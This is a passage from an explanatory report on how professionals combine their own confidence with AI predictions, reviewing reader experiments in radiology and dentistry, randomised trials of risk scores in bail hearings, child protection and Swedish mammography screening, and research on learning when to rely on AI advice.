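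Rezaeian and colleagues also conclude that high confidence led clinicians to rely too much on the AI and lowered their accuracy, but the published figures don't clearly support this. They show a significant drop of 1.5 percentage points for high confidence (p = 0.020) and a much larger but non-significant drop of 8.7 points for low confidence (p = 0.675). For both results to be correct, the estimate for high confidence would have to be about thirty times as precise as the one for low confidence, yet the two conditions have about equally precise estimates for trust, agreement and time. Either the two drops or the two p-values were probably swapped. If the drops were swapped, high confidence lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, but if the p-values were swapped, low confidence caused that drop.

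Corrected figures still wouldn't show the effect of displaying a confidence level. An image on which the AI has low confidence is probably also hard for clinicians, who would do worse on it whatever the screen showed. In the rounds with AI, the clinicians also didn't give their own diagnosis before seeing the advice. They rated their agreement with the AI and gave a separate diagnosis only if they disagreed, so there is no measure of their initial confidence to compare with the AI's.

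### Readings before and after advice

In other studies, professionals judged each image first on their own and then with the AI's help. The results depended heavily on how the AI's mistakes compared with theirs.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 40 qualified radiographers, who take X-rays, and 54 students. Each participant judged three examinations of the arm or hand, drawn at random from a set of 21. The AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21. Participants first answered from the image alone, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its diagnosis with a percentage confidence.

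| Qualified radiographers | Without AI | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 57.4% | 64.9% |
| AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

These figures suggest that the AI and the radiographers could complement each other. The AI alone was right 57.1% of the time, and radiographers without it were within a fraction of a point of that. The radiographers had done best on the examinations that the AI got wrong, so each could correct some of the other's mistakes. But the AI's confidence was a poor guide to which of its diagnoses were wrong. It was 99.3% for a wrong diagnosis in one examination and 83.6% for a correct one in another.

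But the two columns measure different things. Participants gave their first answers for single images and their last answers for whole examinations, after seeing all the images again. A fracture may be visible from one angle and not from another, so they could have improved without any advice. The researchers also asked participants to judge the whole examination just before showing them the AI's diagnosis. Those answers would have been a better baseline, but the researchers left them out of the analysis. About two fifths of the participants used a mobile phone, which may also explain why accuracy was so low.

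In the mammogram study mentioned earlier, ten radiology residents agreed more with two expert radiologists when they used an AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports that without the AI, the residents identified 72.0% of the breasts that the experts considered suspicious, and with it they identified 82.3%. They did not label many more of the other breasts suspicious. The second reading took place four weeks after the first, and the residents could see their original answers, which would have encouraged them to keep most of those answers.

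An AI can also make experts worse at the things it does badly. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*, Gonzalez-Valenzuela, Vu and colleagues (2026) asked six dental students, six dentists and six dental radiologists to look for early tooth decay on 369 tooth surfaces. At least four weeks later, they examined the same surfaces with an AI that marked suspected decay. The AI almost never marked a healthy surface but found only 55% of the decay. Both dentists and dental radiologists were better at finding decay without the AI than with it.

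| Group | Decay found alone | Decay found with AI | Healthy surfaces recognised alone | Healthy surfaces recognised with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 59% | 60% | 95% | 97% |
| Dentists | 72% | 64% | 92% | 97% |
| Dental radiologists | 78% | 70% | 91% | 94% |

Among 152 decayed surfaces and 217 healthy ones, the average dental radiologist missed about 12 more decayed surfaces with the AI than without it, and raised 6 or 7 fewer false alarms. Whether this is worse depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Most of the decay was in the enamel, where the expert panel usually recommended monitoring rather than a filling. In the main analysis, which also accounted for the depth of the decay, only the students improved significantly. The study had too few dentists and dental radiologists to detect a modest change in either direction.

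All three groups became more confident with the AI, including when they were wrong. Among students and dentists, the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers shrank. The AI marked decay without stating its confidence, so clinicians could not tell from the marks which cases were clear and which were doubtful. Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues recommend that such tools display their confidence. The results also suggest that if clinicians come to share the AI's judgment, their own confidence may become less useful for spotting its mistakes.

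### What the designs allow

The table compares how these studies recorded the two confidences and whether they separated the effect of advice from the effect of looking twice.

| Study | Judgment before advice | AI confidence shown | Control for a second look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Probability, with the AI shown afterwards in one design and in random order in another | Original probabilities | Yes, in two of the three designs |
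| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Position on a slider | Original probabilities, with different labels for the source | No |
| Rezaeian and colleagues | None for the same image | Original probabilities | New images in each round, but in a fixed order |
| Rainey and colleagues | Yes or no | Original percentage | No |
| *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* | Grade of suspicion from 1 to 5, and certainty | Original level of suspicion, in four steps | No |
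| Gonzalez-Valenzuela and colleagues | Stage of decay from 0 to 3, and certainty | None | No |

None of these studies deliberately changed the AI's stated confidence or its alignment with the professionals' confidence. They can show how well professionals use the confidence an AI already has, and some recorded enough data to measure how well aligned it was. Even a yes-or-no answer can measure human confidence, since it gives two ordered levels, but 21 examinations are far too few to estimate the frequencies needed to measure alignment.

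The mammography study is better suited to this. The residents' grades of how likely cancer is and the AI's four levels of suspicion are both ordered, so together they form a grid of twenty cells. The residents also had information that the AI lacked, because they saw three-dimensional images while it analysed only flat ones. The 2023 theory is about exactly this situation. But with only 223 breasts, many of the cells would still be nearly empty. The outcome would also again be the opinion of other radiologists.

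The radiology experiment comes closest to a design that could test whether alignment helps professionals. Researchers could use the radiologists' readings without AI to recalibrate CheXpert within each level of the radiologists' confidence. They could then ask new radiologists for their own probability and randomly show them either CheXpert's original probability or the recalibrated one. As in the card game, they would also need a version of the AI that is as accurate as the recalibrated one but no better aligned than the original.

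Such an experiment would cost about $210,000 in radiologists' time alone if it were as large as the one by Agarwal and colleagues, who put that cost at about $10 per patient and collected almost 21,000 patient readings. It might have to be larger, because it would compare two versions of an AI that, on average, made no measurable difference to accuracy.

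## Trials and records from courts, agencies and clinics

The answers that radiologists and dermatologists gave in these experiments did not affect any patient's care. At work, professionals have deadlines, colleagues and legal duties, and their decisions affect real people. Randomised trials in courts, agencies and clinics can show whether a predictive tool improves outcomes for those people. These trials are less useful for measuring alignment, because they seldom record the professional's own confidence and because a decision can make it impossible to learn what would have happened under a different one.

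### A risk score at bail hearings

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to require cash bail first. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, researchers randomly chose half of these hearings and gave the commissioner and the lawyers the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It consists of two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, plus a flag for a high risk of violent crime. A formula calculates them from the person's age, criminal history and current charge. The commissioner also saw a nonbinding recommendation on bail and supervision.

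Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the commissioner had the PSA and 58% without it. People who had to pay $500 or less made up most of that 13-point difference. But the rate of new criminal activity was 28% with the PSA and 27% without it, and missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

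This is typical of the field. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review research on risk scores in criminal justice in *Man and Machine* and conclude that such tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. In December 2019, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that Dane County would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody from January 2020, four years before Griffin and colleagues summarised the final results of the county's trial.

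Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations for the lack of effect. The PSA may have been poor at telling high-risk from low-risk people, and bail may do little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave after a signature bond but not after, for example, a low cash bail. If that is right, even a perfectly accurate score, fully aligned with the commissioner's confidence, could have prevented little crime.

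### Selective labels

To measure alignment at these hearings, researchers would need to know how often defendants would offend if released, at each combination of human and AI confidence. But when a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether they would have offended. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. It also occurs in lending, where a bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid their loans.

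Suppose a tool gives 200 defendants the same high score. Half of them worry the judge and half do not.

| | Released | Offended after release | Detained | Share who would offend if all were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge not worried** | 90 | 27 | 10 | 27% to 37% |
| **Judge worried** | 20 | 5 | 80 | 5% to 85% |

Among the released defendants, 30% of those who did not worry the judge offended, compared with 25% of those who did, an apparent alignment violation of 0.05. But the judge probably released the 20 worrying defendants because something about them was reassuring, so they may offend less often than the 80 who were detained. If 40 of those 80 would have offended, the true frequency among all the defendants who worried the judge is 45% and there is no violation. If only 10 would have, it is 15% and the violation is at least 0.12. The records are consistent with both, so P(Y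 = 1 | h, b) cannot be estimated directly from them.

In Dane County, some people given cash bail pay it and are released. Researchers cannot observe what people given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. If bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of people, most of those who paid behaved as they would have on a signature bond, and researchers could use their outcomes to fill part of the gap. They would still have no such evidence for people who stayed in jail.

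Selective labels also weaken the evidence that the PSA classified people badly. Griffin and colleagues found that the rate of missed court dates rose only modestly with the score, but they could count only people who had spent at least one day out of jail. If commissioners kept the riskiest high-scoring people in jail, the score would look less informative than it was. People with high scores may also have spent less time free, and so had fewer court dates to miss.

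### Comparing mistakes when some are invisible

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) use interim data from the same trial to show that randomly providing the score solves part of this problem. They consider two kinds of mistake: giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves, and requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Researchers can't observe the second kind directly, but they can work out whether the score makes it more or less common.

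Suppose two randomly formed groups contain 1,000 defendants each.

| | Signature bond, no offence | Signature bond, offence | Cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without the score** | 560 | 140 | 300 |
| **With the score** | 555 | 125 | 320 |

Because people were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number who would not offend on a signature bond. With the score, the judge gave a signature bond to five fewer of them, so five more must have received cash bail unnecessarily. The judge also made 15 fewer mistaken releases, so the score prevented ten mistakes overall, although we don't know how many of the 300 or 320 people needed bail. There is no net benefit if unnecessary bail is three times as bad as a mistaken release.

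The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It also assumes that scores from earlier hearings don't influence later ones, which is why Ben-Michael and colleagues used only the 1,891 cases that were a person's first arrest in the data. Judges may still change with experience. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) report that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with this possibility.

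The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendations in 69.9% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and in 75.5% when the judge did. But the share of mistaken decisions did not change significantly for any of the three outcomes.

The court would not have done better by following the PSA either. When the judge decided without it and the two disagreed, the PSA recommended the harsher option in 195 of 284 cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only a range for how well the PSA alone would have done, because it would have released some people to whom the judge gave cash bail. Even so, the PSA would clearly have imposed more unnecessary bail than the judge. When they evaluated decisions by later violent crime, the judge alone was preferable to the PSA alone as long as unnecessary bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. Llama 3, a language model from 2024,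 was also harsher than the judge when they gave it the same facts.

They also looked for the best rule for when to show the PSA to the judge, considering only rules monotone in its scores. The best rule showed the judge the PSA only when the defendant had fairly high scores and the violence flag, and it reduced mistakes by about one percentage point.

### A score for child-protection teams

A similar tool appears to have had more effect in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) ran a randomised trial there from November 2020 to March 2022 with 4,681 children. For some families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 ranking the child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. The score came mainly from the family's history with the agency and didn't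 use the new report. The screen also showed the probability of removal, which was 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

Foster care placement is an imperfect measure for judging such decisions because it depends on what the agency does. A mistreated child whom nobody investigates may never enter foster care. Grimon and Mills therefore used statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency investigated. They combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment, such as injuries and avoidable emergency visits, into an index of harm.

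The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). These children also had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.13 per child compared with 0.17, although this difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the way to combine them into the index. None of the six was significant at the 5% level alone, and a simple count of the separate hospital visits gave a p-value of 0.100. The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but not strong.

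The teams achieved this without following the score, seemingly by choosing better among children with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score, and were about as likely to investigate a low-scoring child as a high-scoring one. The children they decided not to investigate later had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower than the corresponding children in the control group. When they did investigate, they found injuries more often. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score led the teams to talk more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. The score may have saved them the work of piecing together the family's history, but Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that it only reminded the teams to think about it.

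Standard measures of reliance would miss this benefit because the teams did not move towards the AI's ranking. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses a similar tool, guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). High agreement with the tool in such an agency may reflect the guidelines as much as workers' trust in the score.

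The Colorado result also shows a limit of the alignment argument. A high score indicates that a child is at risk, but it doesn't show whether another investigation would help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year. Suppose a new visit would protect one in 100 of these children but five in 100 of those with a middling score. An agency that can visit only one group should choose the middling one, even if risk always rises with both the workers' confidence and the AI's. A monotone policy based on risk would instead send investigators to the highest-scoring group.

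*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include members of the Dane County team, makes this criticism of risk scores in general. A risk score predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes, but a good decision also depends on what will happen if somebody does. The paper proposes a score that accounts for both outcomes and how good or bad each would be. This problem does not arise in the nodule example because a biopsy does not change whether a nodule is malignant.

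### Mammography screening in Sweden

The largest of these trials, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard breast screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

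The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise, so the trial met its aim of showing that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it did not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, and 44% less reading for radiologists with AI.

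Screening with AI found 80.5% of the known cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a normal result. Sensitivity rose mostly because screening with AI found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. With about 53,000 women in each group, the AI group had roughly 75 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers.

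The AI group therefore had over 60 more known cancers, although random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of real ones. Standard screening might have found some of the extra cancers in a later round, and others might never have caused harm. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Following women for two years reduces the selective labels problem because it reveals many cancers that radiologists missed, but slow-growing ones can stay hidden for longer.

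MASAI is strong evidence for this way of organising screening, but we can learn little from it about how radiologists combine their confidence with the AI's. The AI group differed from the control group both in how many radiologists read each mammogram and in what they saw. The trial did not compare readings by the same number of radiologists with and without the AI's marks.

The meaning of the scores also depends on the software version. In a comparison on past mammograms, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%.

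### Fractures in a children's emergency department

Records from a German emergency department come closest to what is needed to measure alignment. Ziegner, Pape and colleagues (2025), in *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department*, collected 1,672 X-ray examinations of injured children. Three inexperienced doctors later looked for fractures, first with only the X-rays and medical history and then with the AI's output as well. The AI drew a box around each suspected fracture and added a question mark if its confidence was low.

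This was a reader experiment using images from ordinary patients, not a field trial. The doctors had no time limit, and their answers did not affect the children's treatment. As in many such experiments, no control group reviewed the images a second time without the AI.

The doctors were right about 87% of patients at first and about 90% after seeing the AI's output. The AI led them to correct a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients, about a third of their mistakes, and to abandon a right one in 1.5%, fewer than 2% of their correct diagnoses. The AI alone was right about 87% of the time, so the doctors and the AI achieved complementarity by a small margin.

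The confidence of both the AI and the doctors helped limit the harm. The AI put a question mark on about 90% of its false alarms. The doctors, sensibly, mostly deferred to the AI when they had been unsure. Where it changed their diagnosis, their average initial confidence was only between 1.4 and 2.1 on a scale from 1 to 4.

These records would allow a direct measurement of alignment. The doctors' first diagnoses and ratings give eight ordered levels of human confidence, from a certain "no fracture" to a certain "fracture". The AI's output gives three: no box, a box with a question mark, and a plain box. Selective labels are hardly a problem, because the researchers established the correct diagnosis from specialists' findings and later examinations, regardless of what the three doctors had said. They excluded only 14 uncertain cases. The doctors also each read enough images to estimate alignment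 for each one separately, although the cells for unsure answers might contain few patients.

### Recording human confidence at work

The table shows what each study recorded that could stand in for human confidence, and which outcomes are missing.

| Setting | What the professional saw | Closest record of h | Missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail hearings | Two scores from 1 to 6, a flag and a recommendation | Decisions made without the PSA | Behaviour on a signature bond of people who received cash bail |
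| Child protection | Score from 1 to 20 | Signs of uncertainty in meeting notes | Harm that investigated children would have suffered without an investigation |
| Breast screening | Marks on suspicious areas | None before the AI's output | Cancers that neither screening nor follow-up revealed |
| Emergency department | Boxes, some with a question mark | Diagnosis and confidence before the AI's output | Very few |

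The three field trials did not need to record h for their main purpose, which was to test whether a tool improves outcomes. That only requires comparing people whose cases were decided with the tool to people whose cases were decided without it. Asking for a judgment before showing the advice also takes time and, as with the veterinary radiologists, can change how much the advice influences the decision.

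The Dane County decisions made without the PSA would not work as a yes-or-no measure of h, even though researchers can calculate the PSA for those cases too. Selective labels would remove the half of the data that matters, because everyone in the "high" row would have received cash bail and nobody would know how they would have behaved on a signature bond. The commissioner's confidence has to be recorded separately from the decision, so that the "high" row includes some people who worried the commissioner but still received a signature bond.

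The Colorado notes have a different weakness, which is that they show whether a team was unsure but not which way it was leaning. Words such as "unclear" appeared in about half of the cases, and the score's benefit was concentrated in those cases. But a team certain of danger would look the same as one certain of safety. In the group with access to the score, the notes also came from discussions in which the team had usually seen the score.

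To measure alignment in use, an agency would have to ask experts to rate their confidence on an ordered scale before showing them the tool's output. It should ask even when the output stays hidden, and store the exact output and software version. It could skip the question in a random subset of cases to test whether asking affects decisions. A team would need either one agreed rating or a private rating from each member, and a violation of alignment found in one team might not occur in the next day's team.

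The missing outcomes are harder to obtain, though randomly hiding the score helps a little. In the example of selective labels, the judge released 20 of 100 worrying defendants, so the true frequency could be anywhere from 5% to 85%. If the judge saw the score for another 100 similar defendants and released 40, of whom eight offended, the range would narrow to 8% to 68%, which is still far too wide to detect most violations.

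Courts could reduce the number of missing outcomes further by asking a second judge, who does not decide the case, to rate the defendant's risk. The outcome would be missing only if the first judge imposed bail, and a lenient first judge would release many defendants whom the second considered risky. Researchers could then measure the alignment between the tool and the second judge with far fewer missing outcomes. A screening programme could offer extra scans to a random sample of women with normal results. Neither method would require anyone to release a defendant or ignore a suspected cancer for research.

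## Whether people learn when to rely on the AI

A doctor who uses the same software for years may learn when it tends to be wrong. Experiments are rarely long enough for that. Wang and Baiocchi found that in the median trial in their review, each participant made only 28 decisions. Four levels of human confidence and ten levels of AI confidence make 40 combinations, so a typical participant would not see them all.

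Many experiments also never tell participants whether they were right. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) gave participants eight decisions and no feedback, to mirror workplaces where feedback is absent or late. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) gave people AI recommendations without feedback and found no learning over time, on average.

Feedback can make a large difference to whether people learn when to rely on an AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they switched to the assistant's answer 67% of the time if it was consistently right and 21% if it was consistently wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Reliance started high and fell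 only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. Two real classifiers would differ much less in accuracy than these assistants, which also argued for their answers instead of showing a probability.

We can therefore expect practice to help only where people find out the outcomes. Even then, it may not reduce the harm from misalignment. If people always treat higher confidence as a stronger reason to act, misalignment will harm their thousandth decision as much as their tenth. If they can learn when higher confidence isn't a stronger reason to act, the harm should shrink, and alignment would matter mainly because it speeds up learning.

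### Regret

Corvelo Benz and colleagues analysed the speed of learning mathematically in their 2026 paper. They consider a learner who makes T decisions in a row. Each time, the learner sees h and b, decides, and then finds out the outcome. The regret is the total utility lost compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start:

R(T) = sum over all T decisions of (expected utility of the best policy − expected utility of the learner's decision).

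Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and the best policy is right 75% of the time. If a doctor is right 65% of the time in her first 200 cases and 75% afterwards, her regret is 20.

Without alignment, she has to learn every pair of confidences separately. If nodules that the software rates at 60% turn out to be mostly malignant when she has low confidence, she can't conclude anything about those it rates at 70%, or about those that worry her more. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that for any way of learning, there is a situation in which the expected regret is at least of the order of

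√(|H| × |B| × T),

where |H| and |B| are the numbers of levels of human and AI confidence. The total grows with the square root of T, so making four times as many decisions doubles the regret but halves the average loss per decision.

With perfect alignment, the best policy has one cut-off for the AI's confidence at each level of h, so she needs to learn four cut-offs instead of forty separate decisions. She can also use each case to test every possible cut-off. For example, if the software gave 60% and the nodule was malignant, only cut-offs below 60% would have led to the right decision.

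The learning algorithm in the paper uses this fact. For each new case, it takes all past cases with the same h, calculates how well each cut-off would have done on them, and applies the best one. Its expected regret under perfect alignment is at most of the order of

√(|H| × T × log T).

The result no longer depends on the number of AI confidence levels because its proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a classical theorem in statistics. The inequality limits the largest error, across all cut-offs, in the estimated share of cases below a cut-off. This limit is the same for ten possible cut-offs as for a million.

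When there are few levels of human confidence compared with the number of decisions, Corvelo Benz and colleagues tighten the bound to the order of √(T × log T). This bound still depends on the number of human confidence levels, |H|, though less than before. They describe it as independent of |H| as well, but the last line of their proof still contains the fourth root of |H|.

These bounds describe how regret grows, and they guarantee little for a doctor with a few thousand cases. The factor log T is about 8 for 4,000 decisions, so if we ignore constants, alignment gives a clear advantage only when the AI's confidence has many more than eight levels. The constants matter too. With four levels of h and utilities between 0 and 1, the regret limit in the proof of the first bound exceeds T until about 8,800 decisions, so before then it doesn't rule out a learner being wrong every time.

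The analysis also assumes that the learner sees the outcome whatever she decides. This holds for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the laboratory results arrive, but not when labels are selective, meaning that the outcome is seen only after some decisions. For example, a doctor who never follows up nodules below her cut-off might never find out that the cut-off is too high. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave open how much alignment helps in such cases.

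### An algorithm that learned from recorded cases

They tested the algorithm on the records from the card game and from the art, cities, sarcasm and census tasks. They sorted human confidence into four levels and used up to 13 levels of AI confidence for the card game and ten for the other tasks. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1. In each of 100 runs, they pooled the cases from all participants in a group or task, shuffled them and fed them to the algorithm one at a time. They compared it with two older algorithms that also use the cut-off structure and with a baseline that learned separately for each pair of human and AI confidence levels.

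The three cut-off learners found the best policy in all four groups of the card game and in three of the four tasks, with lower regret than the baseline. They failed on Census, where the AI's confidence was often in the wrong order even at a fixed level of h, so the best policy was not a set of cut-offs. More data would not fix this, because the algorithm can only choose cut-off policies. The theoretical limit on the resulting loss is uninformative here, because with an MAE of 0.673 it is about 3.4 points per decision, and no decision can lose more than 2.

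The learner in these simulations was an algorithm, not a person. It had a perfect memory and recalculated the result of every cut-off after every case. It processed about 2,000 cases per card-game group, while each player had seen 24. In the Art task it processed 4,701 cases from only 32 paintings, so each painting appeared about 147 times, whereas a doctor's next patient is a new case. Corvelo Benz and colleagues say that the algorithm is meant to show how hard the learning problem is, not to replace the person.

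They see the results as strong support for their claim that high alignment speeds up learning. But they compared different learners on the same data, not the same learner on more and less aligned data. The cut-off learners did well even in the "towards" group of the card game, where alignment was worst.

They could do so because they need only part of the alignment condition, that the outcome becomes more frequent as b rises at each fixed h. In the towards group, the main violation involved h instead: at the same AI confidence, red cards were less common when the player was more confident of red. The algorithm can handle this by setting a higher cut-off for AI confidence when the player is confident than when the player is doubtful. A doctor who did the same would require higher confidence from the software for the nodules that worried her more. The 2023 argument rests on the assumption that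 people will not follow such a rule, so the simulations leave out the human limitation that made alignment important.

### People learning a cut-off

*Learning to Trust* tested how well people learn this kind of rule. In each of 50 trials, its 200 participants watched moving dots of two colours for a second, then saw which colour the AI said had more dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. Both colours had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right.

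The AI was right half the time in every group. In the standard group, its answers were usually right when its confidence was above 50%. That threshold was 75% for the overconfident AI and 25% for the underconfident one. In the last group, the AI's confidence was reversed, so its answers were more likely to be right when its confidence was low.

| AI's confidence | Accuracy in first 10 rounds | Accuracy in last 10 rounds |
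|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

So people needed only 50 rounds to move a cut-off a long way. They had more trouble with the reversed scale, where 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. In a model the researchers fitted to the answers, these participants ended up treating the AI's confidence as nearly meaningless, while the successful ones learned to treat high confidence as low and low confidence as high.

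This suggests that the assumption of monotone policies always holds for some people but only at first for others. The task was easy, in that an ideal observer could have been right 97% of the time. It was also simpler than the problem that misalignment creates. In the four-cell example, the doctor would have to read the software's confidence backwards when a nodule worried her and normally when it didn't, whereas participants in the dots experiment had no confidence of their own to take into account. The experiment therefore can't show how many people would discover a rule like the doctor's.

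### Learning calibration from a miscalibrated AI

Practice with an AI may also change the person's own judgment. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* reports the preregistered blood-cell experiment of November 2026. In the first phase, 300 novices judged the probability that each of 100 white blood cells was a blast, an immature cell that can indicate cancer, and saw the right answer after each judgment. They then judged another 100 cells and saw the AI's prediction after each one instead. Finally, they judged cells with neither feedback nor AI, and the researchers compared 120 of these judgments with those from the first phase.

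A third of the participants saw the classifier's original probabilities, a third saw recalibrated ones, and a third saw only yes-or-no predictions. The original probabilities were too cautious because the classifier had learned from people's probability judgments. Recalibration moved more than 80% of the probabilities to either 10% or below or 90% or above.

The researchers measured calibration error as the average squared gap between the probabilities people stated and how often the cells were blasts, so a score of 0 means perfect calibration.

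| What participants saw | Calibration error before the AI | Change afterwards | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.063 | −0.020 | +3.8 points |
| Recalibrated probabilities | 0.062 | No clear change | +3.0 points |
| Yes-or-no predictions | 0.067 | No clear change | +2.6 points |

Only the miscalibrated display improved people's calibration. The differences in accuracy between the groups could easily be chance.

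This happened because the right level of certainty depends on how accurate the judge is. The classifier was right about 94% of the time, so it should usually have been nearly certain. The novices were right only about 70% of the time, but almost half of their answers were already close to 0% or 100%. The recalibrated AI showed them a level of certainty that their own skill didn't justify. The cautious AI was less certain than its accuracy warranted, but its certainty was close to what would have suited the novices.

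The researchers also fitted a curve to the relation between stated and actual probabilities:

log-odds of a blast = α × log-odds of the stated probability + β.

An α of 1 and a β of 0 mean perfect calibration, and an α below 1 means that people's answers are too extreme. In the group with the original probabilities, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55, so the answers were still too extreme, but much less so. If we ignore β, which was small, a stated 90% meant a true chance of about 65% before and 77% afterwards.

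Participants could have achieved this by becoming more cautious about everything or by learning which cells are hard to classify. The evidence favours the first explanation. The group with the original display improved slightly on a measure of how well people's probabilities separated blasts from other cells, but not clearly more than the other groups. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers removed each person's general tendency to be too extreme and found no sign that the two groups who saw probabilities had gained more information about individual cells than the third group. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that people's confidence drifts towards the AI's.

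The paper uses "alignment problem" in a different sense from this report, to mean the mismatch between the best display for the model and the best display for the learner. General caution moves all of a person's probabilities towards 50% without changing their order, so her alignment with a classifier stays the same. Participants also never revised an answer after seeing the AI's, so we don't know whether better calibration would have helped them decide when to follow it.

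A display that teaches well may work poorly for immediate decisions. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people gained more from advice when the AI looked more confident than it should have, whereas in this study a less confident AI improved people's later judgments more. The benefit may also depend on the user's skill. A specialist whose probabilities are already accurate could become too cautious after months with a display designed for novices. The researchers tested only novices, on one task and in one session. They advise developers to disclose any adjustment to the displayed confidence and to keep the model's calibrated probability available.

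### Defining effects over time

If people change as they use an AI, a single figure for "the effect of AI assistance" is ambiguous. Wang and Baiocchi therefore recommended in July 2026 that researchers estimate four effects, each defined for a particular point in a series of decisions.

| Effect | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Global | AI on every case so far, compared with never having it |
| Immediate | AI for the first time on this case, compared with never having it |
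| Habituation | AI on every case so far, compared with having it for the first time on this case |
| Skilling | AI on every earlier case but not this one, compared with never having it |

Suppose at their 300th case, doctors who have never used the software are right 80% of the time, those using it for the first time are right 77% of the time, and those who have had it all along are right 85% of the time. The immediate effect is −3 points and the habituation effect is +8, for a global effect of +5. If doctors who have just lost the software are right 76% of the time, the skilling effect is −4, which suggests they have lost some of their own ability.

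When a tool harms decisions at first but helps after practice, as in this example, a hospital could let doctors train with it before using it on patients. When an initial benefit fades, doctors may have become too trusting or started to ignore the tool. These two problems need opposite responses, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to tell them apart.

The blood-cell experiment tests people after their AI displays are taken away, so it shows how the displays differed in their effect on people's own skill. It can't show whether any display was better than none, because every group saw some form of the AI's predictions.

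Trials that randomly choose which cases come with AI assistance, as the bail trial in Dane County did, can give a wrong estimate of the effect of providing it on every case. A person who sees the AI on half of the cases gets only half as much practice using it. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, users gradually learn to follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Under that model, if seeing the AI on every case eventually raised accuracy by ten percentage points, a long trial that showed it on a random half of cases would detect only five of those points. An earlier analysis of the Dane County data found no sign that having the AI's score in one case affected later decisions, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

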